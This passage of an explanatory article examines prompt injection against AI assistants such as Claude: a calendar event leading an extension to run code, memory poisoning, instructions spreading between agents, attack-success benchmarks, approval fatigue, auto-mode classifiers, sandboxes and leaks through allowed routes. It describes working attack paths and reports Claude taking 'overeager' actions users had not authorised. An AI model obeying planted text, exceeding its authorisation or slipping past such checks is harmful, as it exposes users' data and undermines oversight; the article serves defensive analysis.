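LayerX says Claude ran the code without a confirmation prompt. Its report doesn't mention the setting that Anthropic says the user must have changed, and the official MCP tutorial describes local servers as requiring permission for each action. The test's configuration therefore probably explains the missing prompt. Paz told the trade publication CSO Online that Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet all ask before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. But the article, *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), doesn't report which settings he used for them, so the comparison is hard to judge.

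LayerX's argument about the design itself is stronger. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software. That is good advice about malicious software, but Desktop Commander was not malicious here. The instructions came from a calendar event, which anyone able to send the user an invitation could have written. A careful user might have investigated both extensions, found nothing wrong with either, and still been vulnerable. The user gives permission for each tool separately, and there is no check on whether text from the calendar should be able to start a program.

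Several experts told CSO Online that this is simply what agents do. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents are meant to chain actions together and that companies should control which extensions their staff can use. Geordie AI likewise argued that every fix would either destroy useful functions or require a solution to prompt injection. But its list of possible fixes omits always asking a person before the agent runs code, which it recommends elsewhere in the same article. Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, told CSO Online that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped desktop extensions without one.

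So Anthropic was probably right that this was not a flaw of the highest severity, and LayerX was right that users needed better protection from the combination. A confirmation that appears whenever outside text precedes a request to run code, and that users can't permanently dismiss, would have solved most of the problem, but it would also have annoyed the developers Desktop Commander is made for. In *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability*, Underhill (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

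### A safe connector can deliver unsafe data

Three months later, Anthropic's engineers described the gap that the company's reply to LayerX had left open. "An audited connector isn't the same as audited data," Anthropic wrote in its May account of how it contains Claude. Its example was a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README, the file that introduces a software project, into the model's context.

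Checking an extension's code, verifying who signed it and pinning its version help protect against malicious programs, but not against malicious text that a legitimate program fetches, such as an email written after a marketplace reviewed the extension. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning tool results as strictly as web pages before they reach the model, though it acknowledges that scanning takes time and misses some attacks.

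Ordinary files carry the same risk. Outsiders reported to Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file in a user's Cowork folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic blocked these uploads by rejecting requests that carry any credentials other than the session's own.

A second agent can help by reading the untrusted material and passing on only the facts. But Anthropic sees a risk that the main agent will trust the report because it comes from inside the system, and so be more likely to follow an instruction that survives in the report than if it had read the same instruction in the original email.

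### Instructions that stay in memory

Much of the harm described so far ends with the conversation, but it can last longer if the planted text gets into something the assistant keeps. Many assistants now store facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style, and load them into later conversations. Memory poisoning means adding a false fact or an unwanted instruction to that store. The assistant then treats it as the user's own preference.

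Researchers at Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to manipulate AI assistants' memory for advertising. Over 60 days, they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and, less visibly, an instruction to change the assistant's memory. The companies were real businesses in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software for building such buttons was marketed as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

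This technique differs from indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives as the user's own message, so a defence that gives the user's words more weight than outside text would not help. Microsoft notes that a document, email or web page can also contain instructions meant to change the assistant's memory. It counted attempts but did not measure how many memories changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods no longer worked on its own Copilot.

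Planted text can also stay in places other than memory features. Anthropic lists project instruction files, shared folders and the working files of scheduled agents, all of which an agent may load again each time it starts. Deleting the original email would not remove a copy from any of these, and disconnecting the connector that fetched it presumably wouldn't either. For stored memories, Microsoft advises users to look through the list in their settings and delete what they don't recognise.

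Planted text can also spread from one agent to another, at least in a laboratory. *Mind Viruses* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested this in a simulation of six agents coding together, as reported in The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). The agents could edit the files that carried their instructions from one session to the next, and the planted text spread through those files.

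The researchers found that the agents soon stopped passing the text on unless it was mainly about its own propagation. A warning about self-spreading instructions, placed in the agents' system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), was therefore a simple and effective defence. Stronger Claude models tended to behave as if they had already received the warning. However, the researchers thought that a text designed to make the model disregard its system prompt might get around this defence.

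### How much of this happens to real victims?

Most of what is publicly known comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts, as LayerX and Rehberger did. Willison's 2025 article lists seventeen products and features that people had reported as vulnerable to this kind of data theft. The list shows that the weakness is common, but not how often criminals exploit it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes demonstrations in controlled settings from what website owners and attackers actually deploy.

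Google did the broadest study of real web pages, using Common Crawl, an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month. It searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model sort the results and then checked them by hand. Many of the results were articles explaining prompt injection. Most of the genuine attempts were pranks, search promotion, requests about how to summarise the page, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data and some tried to delete the files of the assistant's user, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found few signs of the more advanced methods published by researchers.

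Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of cases, so if the total was small, the rise could be only a few more cases. The search relied on known phrases and left out most social media. It also could not cover private mailboxes and calendars, which many connectors read and where an attacker can target a particular person.

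Security companies have found some real attempts by criminals. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of a web page designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page was a scam, with hidden text meant to make the system approve it. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two malicious sites aimed at agents, one a payment scam and the other an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported in October on malware that reached agents through AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents take instructions from.

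Criminals are also selling tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found advertisements on closed forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations with hidden instructions, from about $150 a month. The invitations can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts them. LayerX's demonstration, five months earlier, had also used the calendar. Proofpoint describes the tools as still experimental and suspects that most criminals have had little reason to switch to them, because deceiving people directly still works well.

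All of these firms sell security products, but Proofpoint says that most reporting on the subject has come from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. There is good evidence of attempts, especially at promotion, but much less evidence of successful theft. Google, Microsoft and Proofpoint do not identify any person or company whose assistant handed over data after reading planted text.

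Some users may be victims of planted text without knowing it. Anthropic points out that when such text leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An investigator reading the log would see the user's assistant acting with the user's permission, and no sign that someone else had prompted the request.

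## How well do current models resist hidden instructions?

The shortage of confirmed victims could mean that few criminals have tried, or that the models usually ignore the instructions criminals plant. Laboratories can check the second explanation by attacking their own models, and some publish the results. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time in a test built with the security firm Gray Swan. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test from November, the rate was 10% for the same model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. It depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so both figures may well be accurate.

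### How developers build resistance

Part of the resistance comes from training. In November 2025 Anthropic explained that it plants malicious instructions in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. This training needs a steady supply of good attacks, and people can write only a limited number. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to find and fix weaknesses before it releases a model widely.

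A second layer of defense is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case harmless and suspicious. In the Friday meeting example, it would inspect the calendar event after Google returns it and before Claude acts on it. Anthropic runs such checks, which it calls prompt injection probes, in many of its products. The company points out in its account of how it contains Claude that the classifier can be a small, fast model because it doesn't also have to do the user's task.

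The probes help more in some settings than others. In Anthropic's coding tests, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds. When the older Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its graphical interface, they lowered the rate only from 7.1% to 5.1%. They made almost no difference for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding tests (0.45% without probes, 0.41% with them).

None of these rates accounts for false alarms. A classifier that flagged every email containing a request would stop many attacks, but it would also make the assistant useless for handling ordinary requests, such as a manager's email saying "please deal with this".

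### What the tests count

Gray Swan's current benchmark began as a competition in which people tried to make leading models do serious harm in 28 scenarios, for example by sending out private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. A model's result is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

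A fixed collection like this goes out of date. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had been scoring close to the maximum for several releases. Anthropic's May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, come from that older test. The 0.2% for Opus 5 comes from a different test, which Anthropic chose because it separates strong models better, so it doesn't show that the newer model is weaker.

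An "adaptive" attacker learns from earlier attempts. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. But in the coding test, Anthropic ran Shade against the new models after it had learned on earlier ones. Some of what it learned may concern weaknesses that Opus 5 no longer has, so the coding figure probably makes the model look slightly more resistant than it is.

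The success rate also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Against Opus 5 operating a computer, the attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, so Shade's success rate by scenario was 7%.

Anthropic argues that these tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try repeatedly. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the assistant, and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a company's custom-built agent but weaker for a product like Claude in Chrome, because anyone can subscribe and see how it behaves on their own account.

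### Anthropic's results, setting by setting

The Opus 5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting. The numbers in brackets show in how many scenarios the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
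|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The safeguards for coding and computer use are the probes. Browsing uses auto mode, which also checks outgoing actions. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, carried out the browsing attacks and had ten attempts per scenario instead of 200. The table has no separate row for tool calls, which Claude makes when it uses a connector. The closest figures come from the Gray Swan benchmark, which mixes tool use with coding and computer use. Attacks on Opus 5 in that benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen.

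The improvement from one Opus model to the next is large in every row, but a single score for each model would be misleading because results vary by test. Without safeguards, the browsing attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% of the time against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, but Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.6's results varied even more. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test but failed against 17.8% of first attempts when operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A company that relied on the coding result to pick a model for Claude in Chrome could choose badly.

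Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it did as well or better on every prompt injection test reported. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark. Cheaper models are improving too, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers the October release of Claude Haiku 5.5.

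Opus 5.5 also got worse in a way that matters in offices, as it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters, working from text extracted from the system card, found no figure for how much more likely. It seems right that pasted text is hard to defend against because, as Digital Matters explains, a pasted email looks like part of the user's request, whereas an email that arrives through a connector is labelled as a tool result. Anthropic ran into a similar problem when an employee launched a malicious prompt during an internal phishing exercise. Copying a stranger's email into Claude may therefore be riskier than letting Claude fetch it.

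### OpenAI's and Google's models

Gray Swan's benchmark also allows some comparison between companies. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's summer range, and 43.9% of the time against Luna, from the same range. Among models from outside Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.5%. Anthropic reported these numbers and helped to build the benchmark. However, it tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the original competition, so its result isn't comparable.

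TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's own figures, which show low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools. In October, OpenAI reported the same pattern for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Its failure rate was therefore nearly 300 times as high for indirect attacks, the kind that connectors bring in, as for direct ones (2.87% against 0.01%).

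The direct-attack and pasted-text tests probably measure different things, so this result may not contradict the trouble Opus 5.5 has with pasted text, even though both kinds of attack reach the model inside the user's message. In a direct attack, the user is typically trying to override the developer's rules. With pasted text, the user is honest, and the model has to detect that part of the message came from someone else.

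Comparing OpenAI's 2.87% with Anthropic's 0.2% does not show which model is safer, because the attacks were different. When Opus 4.8 came out, VentureBeat also observed that other developers did not break their results down by setting as Anthropic did.

PromptArmor's test is more useful here because it ran the same attacks on current models from all three companies. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. An attack counted as successful if it caused serious harm, such as stolen data or ransomware.

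| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |

Every percentage fits a total of 210 results per model, which would mean five successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 against each of the Claude models. The difference between Gemini and Claude is probably real, but the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude could easily be chance. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did no better than Opus 5 from July, which is a little surprising.

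PromptArmor also has a commercial interest. It advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, which gives it a strong reason to look for attacks that work. That doesn't make the results wrong, because criminals look for such attacks too. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Opus 5 on both benchmarks, and these are the only two models that both tested. But the success rates differ between the benchmarks, and a user cannot tell which are closer to what they would meet in their own inbox.

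### A hundred attempts on one person

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For Opus 4.7, *p* was about 0.1%. A hundred independent attempts would give 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Anthropic measured 5–6%.

Some of that difference could be due to rounding, since a true rate of 0.055% would be reported as 0.1% and lead to 5.4% after a hundred attempts. These two figures therefore don't prove much. The pattern is clearer for an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

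Repeated attempts break fewer scenarios than the success rate per attempt would predict, because the attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on the hard ones rarely succeed. In the browsing test of Opus 5, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, ten attempts at each would have broken about 41 of the 129. The attackers broke 11, and roughly 44% of their attempts on those 11 succeeded.

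Adaptation can push the result above what the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The measured figure reflects both effects, and the easy-or-impossible effect seems stronger in the published results for Claude.

### One attempt on a million people

An attacker who doesn't care about any particular victim can try everybody once. At a 0.1% success rate, one attempt against each of a million users would succeed 1,000 times. Anthropic likewise points out that one malicious text on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, and that the attacker needn't know who the users are.

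The average of 1,000 holds whether or not the attempts are independent, but the result of a single attack may be far from that average. Suppose that one text in 500 works half the time and the others never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%. An attacker who picks a text at random and sends it to a million people will usually get no victims, but one time in 500 will get about 500,000. Real attacks won't divide so neatly, but people who use the same model are exposed to the same weaknesses, so a low average success rate doesn't rule out a rare and very large incident.

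Several things would lower the number. The attack could only affect users who asked the assistant to read the text and had connected a tool that could do the damage. Benchmark attacks are also stronger than most hidden instructions on the web, where Google found mainly pranks and search promotion. And a text that reaches a million people gives the vendor many chances to notice it and update the classifiers for everyone.

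### What a score of zero means

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the browsing test, in which no attacks succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero. By a common statistical rule, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. Using all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but attempts on the same scenario are too similar to count separately. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

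An outside researcher soon showed how much that last condition matters. A firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 72 scenarios, ran each one ten times, and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, whose ChatGPT test appeared in the previous section, then tried a targeted attack that never told the model to do anything harmful. It succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

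These two results are compatible. The firm averaged over many scenarios, while Rehberger measured how reliably one attack worked once he had designed it. His figure doesn't mean that most attacks on Claude Code succeed, and a developer's computer offers more to attack than a calendar connector does. But his result counts against Anthropic's argument that probes and the check on outgoing actions fail independently, so an attacker has to beat each one separately. If nothing in the incoming text looks like an instruction and each action looks like a reasonable step in the task, the same attack can pass both.

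Anthropic's system cards used to include results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out in July. These bounties are closer to what Rehberger did than any fixed benchmark can be.

### Is the problem going away?

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Sonnet 5 did better in the coding and browsing tests without safeguards. Success rates without safeguards fell by a factor of eight to thirteen between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and a few more reductions of that size would make successful attacks very rare on these tests. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic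 says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and therefore cannot be the only defence.

A model that is sometimes fooled can still hold out against repeated attempts, so the pessimistic argument that any success rate above zero fails against a persistent attacker is too strong if taken literally. Opus 4.5 held out against a hundred attempts in more than a third of cases, and Opus 5 held out against 200 in 13 of the 14 computer use scenarios. Lower success rates also force attackers to make more attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 14 for an even chance of success at a rate of 4.7%, and about 690 at a rate of 0.1%. Someone who sent 690 malicious emails to one office worker would probably be noticed. Proofpoint suspected that most criminals had little reason to switch to these attacks, and they have less reason as success rates fall.

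But a determined attacker can look for the easy cases, as Rehberger did, rather than spread those attempts evenly over easy and hard ones. The average is a poor guide to how many easy cases remain, so low rates are more reassuring for ordinary users, who would mostly meet mass-produced attacks, than for a bank or ministry that someone has singled out.

Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but that the potential damage grows with each new kind of access. Someone whose assistant sorts newsletters can probably accept one failure in a thousand attacks. If the same assistant can pay invoices, a failure could do far more damage and attackers have more reason to try, so a company should not rely on the old failure rate to justify adding the payment tool.

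## Do approval prompts and sandboxes limit the damage?

A company can limit the damage from a failure by having someone check each action before it runs, or by putting files, networks and passwords out of the agent's reach. Claude's products use both methods. Anthropic has published figures on how well the checks work and accounts of how the access limits failed.

### Why people approve almost everything

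At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked for the user's approval before the agent changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. This seemed workable because most users are developers who can read a command and judge the risk. But within weeks, some were approving requests with little attention, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted about 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

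If 99 out of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's August notice also describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on code and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

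The testers used an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than people at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary users. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

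Many users have switched prompts off. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single permissions. They seem to give more thought to one decision about a task than to many decisions about its parts. But a developer might reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to solve the problem, so the higher rate doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous plan.

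Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise coding, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit. It works less well for connectors, because interrupting Claude doesn't unsend an email.

### A classifier in the user's place

Auto mode replaces the user's click with a second model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how it decides. Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without a check. Most of the riskier actions, including calls to outside tools, go to a classifier, which starts with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have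 blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check reduced that to 0.4%.

The full process also let through more dangerous actions than the filter alone. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude was "overeager", meaning that it tried to help by doing something the user had not authorised. The filter missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. Anthropic says that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the full process missed 5.7%.

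In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions.

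The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results and Claude's explanations. Planted text in an email therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and Claude's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The removal also leaves the classifier with less context. In the Friday meeting example, the user says "tell the client" and Claude finds the client's address in the calendar event. The classifier would receive Claude's request to email that address, but not the event that shows whose address it is.

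Auto mode still did far better than the testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to just 943. Auto mode is an improvement for people who click through prompts. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

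The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But these percentages don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Users may also choose manual approval for work they know is risky.

When auto mode came out in March, Willison objected that protections relying on AI are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and networks. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode's classifier, reducing its miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research from 12% to 7%. That is useful progress, but his objection still holds, because a check that misses 7% of attacks can't serve as the outer boundary.

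### When Claude stopped asking by default

Auto mode was opt-in until the summer of 2026. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In September, sessions on Enterprise plans still started with manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's December instructions give auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in current versions on all plans, although users and organisations can choose another mode.

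A second change affects connectors more. On 22 October Anthropic updated its August notice to say that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. For those users, the two pauses in the Friday meeting example no longer happen by default. If the automated check blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

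Anthropic notes that the data in its August notice is specific to Claude Code. It tested auto mode before extending it, but good results on shell commands may not carry over to office work. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who knows the language, but an email with a confidential attachment may look normal, and whether it is safe depends on who receives it.

Some customers have kept human approval for what Claude sends to other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out.

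Whatever the mode, Claude Code does not automatically approve a connector tool that the organisation has marked as requiring approval, provided the setting reaches that session. Asking only about selected tools seems a better use of people's attention than asking about everything, because someone who sees two prompts a day, both about messages to outsiders, is more likely to read them than someone who sees fifty.

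### Containers, sandboxes and virtual machines

Containment limits what the agent can reach, regardless of who approves its actions. Anthropic designed containment differently for each of its three main products, depending largely on how much the agent needs to do and how well its users can judge the risk.

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where the code cannot access the user's computer. But Claude has no lasting workspace there and cannot open files on the user's machine, which rules out much of what people want from an agent.

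A coding agent needs the developer's files and programs, so Claude Code relies on the operating system's sandboxing features. With the sandbox on, shell commands can by default write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved domains. They can still read most of the computer unless the user blocks certain folders. Anthropic says the file and network limits depend on each other, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and get network access.

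Because commands inside those limits can run without approval, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It eases approval fatigue as well as limiting damage. But some developer tools don't work inside it. According to Anthropic, when a command fails for that reason, Claude may ask to run it outside the sandbox, so the protection still depends partly on users who are tired of prompts. Organisations can turn this exception off.

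Cowork, designed for office work, needed a stricter boundary because its typical user can't be expected to judge shell commands. The version launched in January 2026 ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could access only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user had chosen, and passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. But Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out and kept only the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity there. Anthropic now lets them export logs, though it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

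Cowork began running remotely in July 2026, and sessions now run in the cloud by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Some existing desktop installations can still run it locally. Each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. All traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a proxy (a program that relays and filters traffic), which code inside the sandbox cannot bypass. Sandboxes for Enterprise organisations have no network access by default.

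| Design | What it keeps out of reach | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | The user's computer | No lasting workspace and no direct use of local files |
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | For shell commands, writing outside the project and reaching unapproved domains | Some tools fail, and users may have to judge exceptions |
| Cowork's local virtual machine | For code Claude runs, everything on the computer except connected folders | Slower to start, and opaque to company security software |
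| Cowork in the cloud | Private networks, connector tokens, and the user's device unless the desktop app provides access | Anthropic's servers process the files, and local access needs the app online |

The cloud version is probably safer for the user's computer, but it requires more trust in Anthropic. A cloud session sends any local file it opens to Anthropic's servers for processing, which matters to a firm that chose local Cowork to keep its documents on its own machines.

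### Extensions outside the sandbox

Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were harder to audit there and could break when the virtual machine was updated, and because some couldn't reach the databases and other programs they needed. The virtual machine therefore offers no protection if a local server deletes the wrong files.

Local servers do not run in Cowork's cloud sessions, which partly closes this gap. But Anthropic's description of its administrator settings suggests that a cloud session may still use a local server through the desktop app unless the company using Cowork disables such servers.

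Claude Code has a similar gap. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not MCP servers or hooks, which run on the user's computer. To restrict those too, a developer can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that Anthropic publishes. A developer who says they run Claude Code "in a sandbox" may therefore not have restricted its extensions.

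Anthropic's sandbox doesn't control what a connector does in another company's system. When Claude moves a meeting in Google Calendar, for example, the event changes on Google's servers. When Cowork runs in the cloud, it keeps the connector's token outside the sandbox and makes the call from elsewhere on Anthropic's servers, so malicious code in the sandbox can't copy the token and use it later. But Claude can still request anything the token permits.

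A network setting may therefore restrict Claude less than it seems to. If an administrator gives the sandbox no network access but leaves Gmail connected, Claude can presumably still send email, because the connector call doesn't come from the sandbox. Anthropic makes the same reservation about the local virtual machine, saying that a compromised Claude could reach only the chosen folder "until the user adds connectors".

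Once a connector is in use, OAuth scopes and tool permissions do much of the work that a sandbox does for files.

### Two leaks through permitted routes

Even a sandbox that works as designed can let data out. In the Cowork flaw mentioned earlier, a planted file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account without escaping the virtual machine. Cowork must contact Anthropic's own service to function, so that address was on the list of allowed destinations. The proxy checked the destination and let the data through, but the same address also accepts file uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

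Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to that service only if they carry the session's own token. The proxy had to run there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

Anthropic now suggests thinking of the list of allowed addresses as a "capability grant", since allowing an address allows everything the agent can do there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. A company that allows a code-hosting site so that Claude can download software, for example, also allows Claude to publish files there. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's built-in filter checks the site's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloading from publishing. Companies that need finer control can add their own proxy that inspects this traffic.

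Approval of a site also covers features the site adds later, such as a way to share files publicly. Similarly, an approved connector can gain tools that nobody reviewed.

Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, mentioned earlier, exposed another weakness. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like a normal request from a colleague, but one of its steps told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the exercise tested only one prompt, this figure isn't a general success rate for phishing, but it does show that the result was repeatable.

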